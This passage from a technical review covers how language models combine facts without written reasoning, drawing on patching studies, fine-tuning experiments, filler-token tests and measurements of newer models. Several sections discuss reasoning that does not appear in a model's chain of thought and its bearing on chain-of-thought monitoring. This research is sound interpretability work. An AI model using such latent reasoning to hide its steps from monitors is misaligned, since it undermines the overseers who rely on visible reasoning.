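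A swap can have no effect because it is made at too late a layer, and *MicroLens* (2026) shows how abrupt this cutoff can be. It gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt ending in "Q: Russia" and copied in the vector for "Japan" from a matching prompt, one layer at a time. The model answered "Tokyo" when the vector was copied in at layer 21 or below, and "Moscow" at layer 22 or above. The prompt names the country, so no bridge is involved, but changing a bridge's vector also has no effect once later tokens have copied the information from it.

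A swap through the Jacobian lens works only at layers where the lens can already read both words. In a prompt that asks for the opposite of "undue", swapping the word for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. For "comfortable" and "unfold", no layer worked, because the lens first ranked "comfortable" among its top five words at layer 23, after the information had moved elsewhere. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unused unless swapping the whole vector at the same place also fails, a check that *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* ran.

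### A country known only from its flag

Huang and Wang study vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They show Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and ask for the capital of the country it represents. The country is the bridge, and neither the image nor the question contains its name. The first hop differs from the one in "the singer of 'Superstition'" because the model has to recognise a picture.

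Exchanging two name directions, as Gurnee and colleagues did, often isn't enough here. With the Canadian flag, this swap made the model answer "Australia" when asked for the country, but it still named Ottawa as the capital. Huang and Wang therefore describe each country with up to 35 directions, which they choose one at a time to reconstruct what distinguishes its vector from those of other countries. For Canada, the set includes "Canadian" and "maple". With $P$ for the projection onto the directions of both countries, and $h^s$ and $h^t$ for the vectors from the Canadian and Australian runs, the edited vector is

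$$h' = (I - P)\,h^s + P\,h^t$$

so everything outside those directions stays Canadian. With 25 directions per country, the model answered "Canberra". Across pairs made from 50 flags, as few as five directions per country redirected nearly every answer about a capital, whereas a broad set of spellings, translations and related word forms redirected fewer than half. A country therefore seems to take up more of the vector than its name does, and a search for a single name token, as with the logit lens, may miss much of it.

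Huang and Wang also tested 40 questions with a further step, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the flag's country. The Canadian flag leads to Ontario through two bridges, Canada and Ottawa. Replacing Canada with Greece changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The model wrote "Athens" before "Attica", so the second bridge was already written when it produced the final answer. In a question about airport codes, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer from "CPH" to "SIN" instead of "KIN". Huang and Wang chart the success rates for the 40 cases without stating them in the text. They say that 25 directions per country redirected more answers than the country's name or its word forms, and that swapping the capital's directions as well raised the rate further. Replacing the whole vector produced the target answer every time.

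The edits covered every layer of the language part of the model, which makes them powerful but gives little information about when the model uses the country. The replacement also comes from a run whose correct answer is "Canberra", and in the later layers that run's vector holds the answer. Huang and Wang excluded the words for the capital when they chose the directions, but other directions may still overlap with the capital.

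Their most useful experiment tests whether the model's answer depends on the country. They replaced the country's directions with those from a run on a plain grey image and counted how often the right answer became wrong. In the reverse test, they put the country's directions into the grey-image run and counted how often the right answer appeared. With 35 directions, the reverse test recovered about 85% of answers. But the directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases, and removing them disrupted only a small minority of the original answers.

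The country was usually enough to produce the capital, but the model usually still produced the capital after Huang and Wang removed part of the country's representation. The model may associate the flag directly with the capital, like the shortcut alongside the Texas route. Or removing the 35 directions may leave enough of the country in the vector for later layers to recover it. Across nine models from three families, larger models' answers depended less on these directions, which fits either explanation.

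### Heads that are said to carry the bridge

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads that carry the bridge to the answer, whereas most interventions change the bridge itself. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish that follow the design of Biran and colleagues. They kept only the questions for which the model answered both single hops correctly and failed both shortcut versions. Of 10,059 such questions in English, Llama answered 3,538 correctly, a compositionality gap of 65%.

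They first estimated how much each of a model's 5,120 heads matters for three kinds of question. The first kind asks for the bridge, the second is the full two-hop question, and the third names the bridge and asks only for the second hop. After putting the three importance scores on a common scale, written $z$, they combined them for each head:

$$\text{score} = z(I_{\text{first hop}}) + z(I_{\text{two-hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second hop}})$$

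A head scores highly if it matters when the model must infer the bridge and matters less when the prompt supplies it. Kim and colleagues took the heads with the highest scores in all five languages, replaced each head's output with its average over other prompts, and kept the head if this made the right answer less likely. They found 70 general heads in Llama, mostly in layers 14 to 38 of 80, and 42 in Qwen, in higher layers. They also selected smaller sets specific to single languages.

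On two-hop questions that the models had answered correctly, replacing the outputs of all the general heads together reduced the right answer's typical probability to between 13% and 43% of its previous value, depending on the model and the language. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 5% at most.

These heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge is weak. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge only for the language-specific heads, and they decoded the full vector of the layer that contains each head. This shows that the bridge was present at that layer, but not which head put it there. A head passed if at least one of five attempts succeeded. When they required at least three, Llama's set for Japanese shrank from 31 heads to 13, and its sets for Korean, Chinese and Spanish shrank from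 28 heads in total to one. They didn't run this check on the general heads, which had the largest effects, so those heads could be moving the head entity or the relation instead. The group test used only two-hop questions, so it doesn't show how much the same heads contribute to ordinary recall.

### Interventions on failed queries

Kim and colleagues also tried to correct failures, which is rare in this literature. They multiplied the outputs of selected heads by up to two while the model answered questions it had got wrong. Doubling the language-specific heads corrected 5% to 17% of failures, depending on the model and language, compared with 2% to 4% for random sets of heads. On questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, doubling the general heads corrected 37% to 52% of failures in Llama and 12% to 35% in Qwen. Random heads corrected an average of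 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

The treatment also lowered accuracy on questions that the models had answered correctly, from 100% to 89.5% in Llama and 87.3% in Qwen. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, doubling the heads in Llama corrected 90 wrong answers and made 22 right answers wrong.

Amplification can only strengthen what the heads already move, so in the rescued queries the network must already have held information that helps to produce the answer. If these heads move the bridge, this is evidence that it was not missing in those cases. But they may instead move the answer, which the network had already found and then ranked too low. Kim and colleagues first describe the failures as a circuit with too little weight, but in their discussion they report that the size of the general heads' outputs differs by no more than 1% between successful and failed runs. The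 heads may therefore be sending the wrong content, or sending it in the wrong direction. They leave reading the bridge in failed runs to future work.

Neither back-patching, the Texas swap, nor the experiment on cities in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* replaced the bridge in a failed query. Back-patching changes failed queries but doesn't insert a different bridge, and the other two experiments used only questions that the models answer correctly.

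Such an experiment could start from queries like those of Kim and colleagues, where the model knows both facts and the obvious shortcuts don't work. Researchers would first swap the whole vector in queries the model answers correctly, to find the positions and layers where the answer depends on the bridge. In the failed queries, they would then insert a different bridge there, once in the representation the model forms when it infers the bridge and once in the one it forms when it reads the bridge's name. If neither insertion ever changes the answer to a query, the problem would probably lie in the second hop itself.

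## Whether separately learned facts can be combined

If a shortage of layers were the only reason models fail two-hop queries, the way a model learned the two facts would matter only if it changed where they were stored. Researchers can test this by teaching a model invented facts. They then know exactly what the model has read about those facts, and ordinary text can't have supplied a shortcut to the answer.

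### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) without restricting the layers. The experiment that forced facts into chosen layers was a variant of this set-up.

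For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with chain of thought and once directly. This gave the models examples of combining two facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. Thirty rewordings of every question and answer brought the total to 68,580 training examples. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

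All four models learned the single facts, and with chain of thought they answered the new two-hop questions well. Without it, every model's accuracy stayed at chance, about 0%. Accuracy can miss small improvements, so Balesni and colleagues also tracked the test loss of Llama and Qwen. This loss stayed about as high as the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions, so training had barely raised the probability of the right city.

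This rules out missing knowledge as the cause. Like the forced-layer experiment, it also counts against depth as the only obstacle. It doesn't show whether the models computed the bridge entity in a form they couldn't use or never computed it.

Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge at the end of the description, at block 10 of 32. One version scored the bridge with the logit lens, and the other pulled the vector towards the bridge's input embedding. Both terms fell on the training questions, but on the 243 test chains they stayed close to chance, and two-hop accuracy didn't improve. At that position, the model had learned to produce the bridges it was trained on, but not new ones. We would expect this if the network never computed the bridge in the test queries, although the check covered only one layer and one position. Because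 the bridges didn't form there on the test chains, the experiment didn't test whether a well-formed bridge would have helped.

The training data did little to favour a general method over memorisation. Each bridge belonged to only one chain, so a model could fit all 450 two-hop answers by memorising them. Those chains had one two-hop fact for every two single facts, a ratio of 0.5, whereas the small transformers trained from scratch needed a ratio above about 5 to learn a general method. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that they kept this ratio fixed.

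### Facts that share a document or a prompt

When the two facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document, in the order of the chain, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some new two-hop questions without chain of thought. Separating the two facts with sentences about the same couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Separating them with facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and using facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance.

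Balesni and colleagues suggest that when both facts appear in one document, the model learns to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ", so it doesn't need Hay. If so, the result supports the claim that models can answer correctly without the bridge. It doesn't explain why models fail when the facts are in separate documents, because a direct association would help whether the bridge comes too late or can't be used at all.

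Another test used no fine-tuning and instead listed the facts of the relevant chain and ten others in the prompt, in random order. Llama again scored above zero. Because the prompt contains Hay's name, this test removes all three suspected problems at once, as chain of thought does, so it can't distinguish between them.

Models can also fail to combine facts that are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on prompts of seven short sentences. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asked the question. No model reliably scored above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and other wordings and answer formats didn't change this.

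### One invented fact and one natural fact

Balesni and colleagues then used invented facts for the first hop only. They wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on one set, they asked it for properties of the real thing, such as the language's release year or creator.

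The model answered more than 99% of the first-hop questions and about 65% of the second-hop questions. Without chain of thought, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, well above chance. No pretraining text could have linked a fictional person to Scala's creator, so these answers must depend on the programming language that connects them. This is strong evidence that models don't only use shortcuts. But the model still failed most of the questions for which it probably knew both facts, since 20% is less than a third of 65%.

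Balesni and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from experiments on real-world facts alone or invented facts alone. Models may succeed on real-world questions because the facts appeared together in pretraining text. They may fail on invented facts because the set-up is artificial, and someone who saw only that failure could wrongly conclude that models can't reason in several steps without writing them down. That mistake matters for AI safety because it would make monitoring a model's chain of thought look more dependable than it is.

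### Why a natural fact might supply a usable bridge

Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference between 0% and 20%. They hypothesize that failures come from a mismatch between output and input forms, but fine-tuning teaches "Scala" as an output just as it does "Hay", so something about Scala must make the mismatch less damaging.

Pretraining may have already taught the upper layers the second fact. Text about Scala may often use its creator or release year in the kind of chain a two-hop query needs. If so, the query about Nadia would resemble the OI queries, where only the first fact had not appeared in a chain during training. Small transformers mostly got those right. The query about Russ would resemble the OO queries, where neither fact had appeared in a chain, and which the small transformers failed. Nobody has checked which natural facts appear in chains in Llama's pretraining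 data.

Another conjecture is that the familiarity of the bridge entity matters more than how the model learned the second fact. When Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7B an invented mayor for Tokyo, the model could use this new fact fairly well as a second hop, which is unexpected given the comparison with OI queries. The bridge there was a real city, whereas in the experiment that failed it was Hay, a person about whom the model had learned two facts. Balesni and colleagues chose single-token names, many of which are ordinary English words, so the vector for "Hay" may still mostly represent dried grass.

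One test would be to teach a model two invented facts about a real bridge entity, for example that Russ's favourite language is Scala and that a new Scala conference takes place in Showing. If the model could combine them, the likely reason would be that it already knew about Scala. If it couldn't, how it learned the second fact would matter more than whether the entity was familiar.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on changed facts with familiar bridge entities, such as a person's new citizenship of Japan. The models could state the new facts but answered only about 30% of two-hop questions that depended on them, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector at the end of the description ("that person's country" in this example) was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of these questions at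 layer 24 of 28, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

Shi then replaced that vector with the one the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So the models still had the second fact in layers where they could use it.

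Shi concludes that fine-tuning represents the bridge entity in a form suited to outputting its name, while the second hop needs a form it can use as input. The replacement experiment doesn't separate this from two other explanations, that the new bridge appears only near the output or doesn't appear at all. Either would also leave the old bridge in place, and the inserted vector avoids all three problems because it is certain to be present, early enough and in a usable form.

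The proposed repair adds a term to the fine-tuning loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(d) - e_t(o)\|^2}{\|e_t(o)\|^2}$$

where $h_t(d)$ is the vector at the end of the description at layer $t$, and $e_t(o)$ is the vector the original model forms at that layer when it reads the new entity's name. A similar term keeps the vectors for other people unchanged. On the fictional people and real entities of Balesni and colleagues, this raised Llama 3 8B's two-hop accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model got 67% when the question named the real entity. The two loss terms that Balesni and colleagues had tried reached 17% and 22%.

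The network had the same number of layers throughout, so depth didn't determine the 17%. But the target vector comes from layer 18 of 32, and by then the model has probably added attributes to the name. Training the description to match that vector may teach the network to load the answer along with the bridge. The method also needs a bridge that the model can already read, so this result doesn't show how to repair a chain through Hay.

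### Composed facts in the pretraining text

Facts from pretraining might behave differently from facts added by fine-tuning. To control the pretraining text, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two halves and kept each person's friend and enemy in the same half as that person.

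Each person had an ordinary biography written in five wordings. When the pretraining text contained only these biographies, the model correctly answered 97% of the single-hop questions and 1% of the two-hop questions about the held-out half of the people. Models with three and six times as many parameters also answered only 1% of the two-hop questions. This confirms that the compositionality gap can arise even when a model knows the separate facts.

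Karmim and colleagues then added text that joined two facts about people in the other half (the exposed people). They tried nine kinds of added text, which varied in whether they used sentences or structured triples and whether they named the bridge. The first kind contained only single facts. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out people.

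| Added pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people not used in fine-tuning | Two-hop accuracy, held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Triples without the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Triples with the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Triples, with and without | 69% | 1% |
| Sentences, with and without | 68% | 1% |
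| Sentences and triples, with and without | 76% | 1% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% |

The high figures are weaker evidence of chaining than they look. The test people were new to the fine-tuning questions, but the pretraining text had included two-hop statements about them that left out the bridge, like "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The model could therefore recall a stored answer without identifying the friend. Text that named the friend didn't help on its own, possibly because the model always had the name in front of it when it predicted the city.

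In all six formats that worked, the model also did worse on questions where it knew both single facts than it did overall (60% against 76% for the best format). If it were chaining the facts, it should have done better on those questions, unless Karmim and colleagues calculated the two figures under different conditions. They suggest that the added text taught the model associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.

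This favours the view that the model can answer correctly without going through the bridge entity. The failure on held-out people doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because the model was never trained to use those people's facts in a chain, which could cause the failure under any of them.

Karmim and colleagues call exposure during pretraining a necessary condition for composition. Their design doesn't fully support this claim, because no held-out person had an exposed friend, so they tested only chains in which neither fact had been used in a chain before. In the experiment with Scala, the fictional people had never appeared in a composed context, and Llama still answered about 20% of the questions. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether natural text, which often puts related facts near each other, could replace the added statements.

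*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) separately excluded facts from the first-hop and second-hop positions in its two-hop training questions. Its models could use a fact in a given position only if they had seen it there in training. The second-hop result agrees with the results from small transformers, but the first-hop result does not, since those transformers did well on OI queries. Their success depended on the share of chained facts, so the mix of training data may explain the disagreement.

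### Practising the second hop without a chain

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, asked whether a model could learn to chain OO facts without seeing them in a chain. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 invented entities and 20 relations, with 5% of the facts kept out of all two-hop examples. They then presented every single fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

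| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop query | "Superstition" | singer | mother | Lula |
| Fact with placeholder | (placeholder) | Wonder | mother | Lula |

The name is now written where the model would otherwise have to work out the bridge entity. Accuracy on OO queries eventually became perfect, whereas it stayed near zero in ordinary training.

Removing parts of the recipe helped show what it depended on. When only O facts used the placeholder format, the model failed on OO queries. When all I facts but only some O facts used it, the model succeeded partially. Without any two-hop examples, it failed on I facts as well. The model apparently needed to practise chaining with I facts, and to see I and O facts in a common format that let the skill carry over to O facts.

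The result shows that an eight-layer network is deep enough for these queries. It fits the explanation based on form, because the new format puts an entity's written name and its inferred version in the same position. But training on this format could also have stored a second copy of each fact in the upper layers, which would fit the lateness explanation. Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show which happened. In a larger and sparser dataset, accuracy rose later and hadn't reached 100% when training stopped. Natural language also has no fixed position for a second hop.

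Most controlled experiments of this kind train a model to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a dataset to test whether this difference matters. A standard transformer and two looped designs answered almost no questions correctly when the bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

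They then designed looped models that pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding, the form a written name would have. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on answers, which favours the explanation based on form. With training on every token, however, accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model could still recall both facts, so supplying the bridge in a usable form isn't always enough.

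### How much training data longer chains need

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* measured how many composed questions a model needs to see. It trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on the facts about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations, together with two-, three- or four-hop questions about them. A task counted as learned when the model reached 80% accuracy on questions it hadn't seen.

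| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

On a smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, the model needed about 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions for the three chain lengths, from shortest to longest. The paper reasonably describes this growth as exponential, but the study covered only those three lengths and a few widely spaced amounts of data, and it didn't look for the smallest sufficient number of two-hop questions. Longer chains required a smaller share of the possible questions.

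A 12-layer network got 6.3% of the test questions right after training on a million four-hop questions, and the same network got 100% with two million. Someone who had stopped at a million might have concluded that the network was too shallow, when it needed more data. The experiment doesn't show whether the model trained on less data was missing the bridge entity or failing to use it.

To find out why longer chains need so many training questions, the study limited the first two hops of the four-hop questions to one relation each. The model then learned the task from 20,000 questions. The paper concludes that the number of training questions needed depends on the number of ways to combine relations, not on the number of facts in a chain. But fixing those relations also lets a model learn to go directly from each person to the entity two steps away, which would shorten the chain.

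The order of training mattered too. When the model learned two-hop questions first and longer ones in later stages, it needed about 40,000 three-hop questions and 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. The staged models first learned to look up early hops in shallow layers, then added later hops in the layers above. Feng and colleagues likewise found that OLMo-7B learned to use a fact better when it had learned the fact before its consequences.

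The paper also argues that a transformer needs more layers for longer chains. Its theorem assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. For $k$ hops, $p$ bits per number, vectors of $d$ numbers and $H$ attention heads, the required number of layers satisfies

$$L \geq \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

In a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with $d = 768$, $H = 12$ and 32-bit numbers, the denominator is about 2.4 million. The theorem would therefore allow a single layer to handle chains of up to about 2.4 million hops, so it sets no practical limit. Activation patching on the trained four-hop model gives better evidence that longer chains need more layers. Changing the entity reached by the first hop mattered mainly in the first layer, changing the second hop's entity mattered mainly in the next two, and later hops depended on deeper layers.

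## What newer models do without chain of thought

Nearly all experiments on the inner workings of networks use small open models or models trained from scratch. Outsiders can't read the internal vectors of the strongest commercial models, but they can test how often those models answer two-hop questions correctly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published such a count in January 2026, in a post on the online forum LessWrong. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model is unlikely to have learned this pairing from its training text, because people writing about Tesla have no reason to mention radon. A model that guessed using only the fact that people tend to die between 60 and 95 would name the right element about 3% of the time.

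Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, and Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. The best models of 2024 correctly answered about 6% of the SOCRATES queries whose bridge is a year, which is also a number. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of the three-hop questions correctly unaided, and 34% when the prompt also contained 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on). These filler tokens, as researchers call them, carry no information about the question, and earlier tests didn't give models this help.

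### Checking that a model doesn't reason in writing

Many current models write reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers may not show them. A score without chain of thought therefore depends on how well the researchers suppressed these tokens.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, turned off the reasoning setting and began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the answer had to come next. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let users start the reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that the results for these three may be skewed by selection effects. This could happen if, for instance, a model followed the required format more often on easy questions. Open models allow a more direct method. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, which had been trained to reason in writing, an empty reasoning block that was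 already closed.

In September 2026 Subramani told two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, to give the answer on their first token. OpenAI's API reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model. Subramani adds that Astra sometimes failed the hardest questions, which would be surprising if it were writing out hidden steps. This is good evidence that the models answered without chain of thought, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own token counts. Subramani also suspects that it may be hard to completely prevent Claude models from reasoning.

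### How long a chain newer models can follow

Subramani's test was informal, with 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times on both models. Several prompts are versions of one question. The model has to identify the inventor who gave an airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The shortest version identifies the airport as the one serving Belgrade. Each longer version replaces one more name with a description. Belgrade becomes the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, then the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm becomes Albert Einstein's birth city.

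| Place or person named in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between the Danube and Ulm versions could be due to chance, given 50 runs. The drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that, although Einstein's birth city is surely an easy fact for Astra. The last figure may also mean little, because most inventors' surnames have between four and ten letters, and a guess among the seven corresponding elements would be right about 14% of the time.

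Another question was about a physicist whose first name begins like the name of the grain used for sake. Astra always answered it correctly and Sol never did. When the question replaced sake with the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white, Astra was still always right, and Sol was right 5% of the time. This version nominally adds two hops, but the flag, the drink and the grain are all closely associated with Japan, so Astra may not have needed every hop. Subramani has the same reservation about some of the questions and estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Repeated runs show how reliably a model answers one question, not how well it would do on others with the same number of hops.

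Subramani ran the test after hearing that Astra could solve, without chain of thought, problems that take people about 30 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take people two or three minutes. Leaked test problems seemed the most likely cause, so Subramani made up new questions. Astra succeeded on those, which makes leakage a poor explanation here.

Subramani now favours another explanation, that Astra is a looped transformer. A second pass would give it another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers, and the loop could pass back far more information than one written token holds. Looping could therefore help whether recall fails because the bridge arrives too late or because it is in the wrong form, and it did help the small transformers trained on invented facts. But the looped designs that Zhang and Chen trained failed on unfamiliar bridges until the second loop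 received the bridge as a token embedding. Astra's bridges, such as Belgrade, have presumably appeared in many chains in its training text, so it may not fail in the same way. Subramani's test can't establish whether Astra loops or whether looping explains the difference between the two models, since they differ in many other ways. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain to Astra being more intelligent, which doesn't identify a mechanism.

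Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made a larger measurement of open models in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, with 200 chains of each length, using 30 relations that have only one value, such as a film's director or a person's birth year. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if one entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. They tested each model only on chains for which it could answer each hop separately.

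With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions from memory. Since the models could recall every individual fact, their compositionality gap was 36% to 63%. No model answered more than 12% of the questions with four or more hops. The filter is weaker than the one used for SOCRATES because it searches a database rather than text, so a head entity and its answer may have appeared on the same page in a model's training data.

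Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. All three models then answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. This may be partly because attention can retrieve a written fact in any layer that has a suitable head, and because the model can start joining the facts while it reads them. But the difference between recalling facts from memory and reading them in the prompt doesn't favour any of the three explanations, for the same reason as in the earlier test that listed the facts about Russ and Hay.

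But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points, the models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Points averaged about three neighbours each, and the answer had to exclude points that were also direct neighbours. Finding a correct answer therefore requires a search, whereas a chain of single-valued relations has only one path to follow.

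### Extra tokens add positions but no layers

Filler tokens didn't always help. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which replacing a commercial model's chain of thought with dots brought no benefit. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 newer models by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 between question and answer, and gave each model ten solved examples in the same format. The effect varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash gained about as much on the arithmetic. None of the seven open models clearly gained on the arithmetic, although several improved at multiplication. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, since it scored 99.8% on the arithmetic and 98.5% on the multiplication without filler.

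Repeating the question can have a similar effect. Baherwani and colleagues credit Greenblatt with showing this for recent models on mathematics. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repetition helps models that answer directly. When the models were asked to think step by step, repetition significantly improved results in only 5 of 28 tests and worsened them in one. This is unsurprising, according to the paper, because written reasoning often begins by restating the question.

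Neither method makes the network deeper, so the number of layers still limits how many dependent steps the model can perform, regardless of the number of positions. Repeating "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" does change what each position can attend to. In the second copy, "mother" and "singer" come after the first "Superstition", so their positions can retrieve Stevie Wonder from it, but only in layers above the one where that information appears.

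On a strict version of the lateness view, extra tokens should therefore help very little. If the model identifies Wonder only above the layers that store the fact about his mother, later positions can't send that information back down to them. Extra tokens could still help if the model identified him at an earlier layer in one of the added positions, which would rescue queries that had only just missed. But nearly doubling Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score seems a large gain to come from near misses alone. The result at least means that the model had enough layers for many of the questions it was getting wrong.

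A gain from dots is easier to explain if the problem is the form in which the model represents the bridge entity. A dot has almost no content of its own to represent, so the model could represent the bridge at the dot's position without mixing it up with the song or the prediction.

The view that the bridge is often missing is also consistent with a gain from filler, because each added position gives the model another chance to do the first hop. Unlike the other two views, it predicts that when a model answers a query correctly only with filler, the bridge should be unreadable without the filler. Researchers could check this by decoding the bridge from the same query with and without filler. If the bridge is readable without filler, then filler helped with the second hop.

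An accuracy gain from filler tokens doesn't by itself show that they hold any part of the calculation. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, the benefit persisted even after they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, so those positions couldn't have contained any part of the calculation. Extra tokens also shift the positions of later words and change how attention spreads, and either might help. The benefit also depended on the choice of filler. The sequences that did the most harm without solved examples worked best when the prompt had five or ten. On their own tasks, however, Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help, as we would expect if the filler positions have to attend to the question.

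### What can be decoded from filler positions

Brauer and colleagues studied the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). They used four kinds of question, two of which have an unwritten bridge much like the ones in this literature. The first of these asks for a letter in the name of a capital city or chemical element that the question only describes, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The second asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93. The third kind of question adds the atomic numbers of two named elements. The last is a set of small equations in which one made-up variable depends on another, so the model computes every intermediate value from the prompt and recalls none.

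They read the filler positions by applying the logit lens in the upper half of the layers. They subtracted each token's average probability over all the examples, which removes words that score highly whatever the question, and then summed the scores over all layers and filler positions. In the fifth column of the table, the intermediate value counts as found if it was among the two highest-scoring tokens of the relevant type (numbers or words). For the last column, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the top 50 tokens without the question and allowed two guesses. Both decoding columns cover only questions the tested model answered correctly, and the two atomic numbers both had to be found.

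| Task | Model | Right without filler | Right with filler | Intermediate in top two tokens | Found by Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of an unnamed city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
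| Letter of an unnamed city or element | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% | 62% | 90% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

The intermediate answers are usually readable at positions that contain only dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet. For capital cities alone, DeepSeek V3's top two tokens included the bridge in 58% of cases. Chance matches are less of a worry here than with Patchscopes, because when Brauer and colleagues gave Claude the tokens from a different question, Claude found the right intermediate answer about 1% of the time.

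The last column is less reliable for the two atomic numbers. With both numbers removed from DeepSeek's list and random ones put in their place, Claude still named the right pair in 39% of cases, because the list also contained element names from which it could work out the numbers (boron is element 5). Those names come straight from the question, so reading "boron" at a dot doesn't show that DeepSeek had retrieved the 5. The fifth column is better evidence of retrieval, and DeepSeek's figure there is only 35%.

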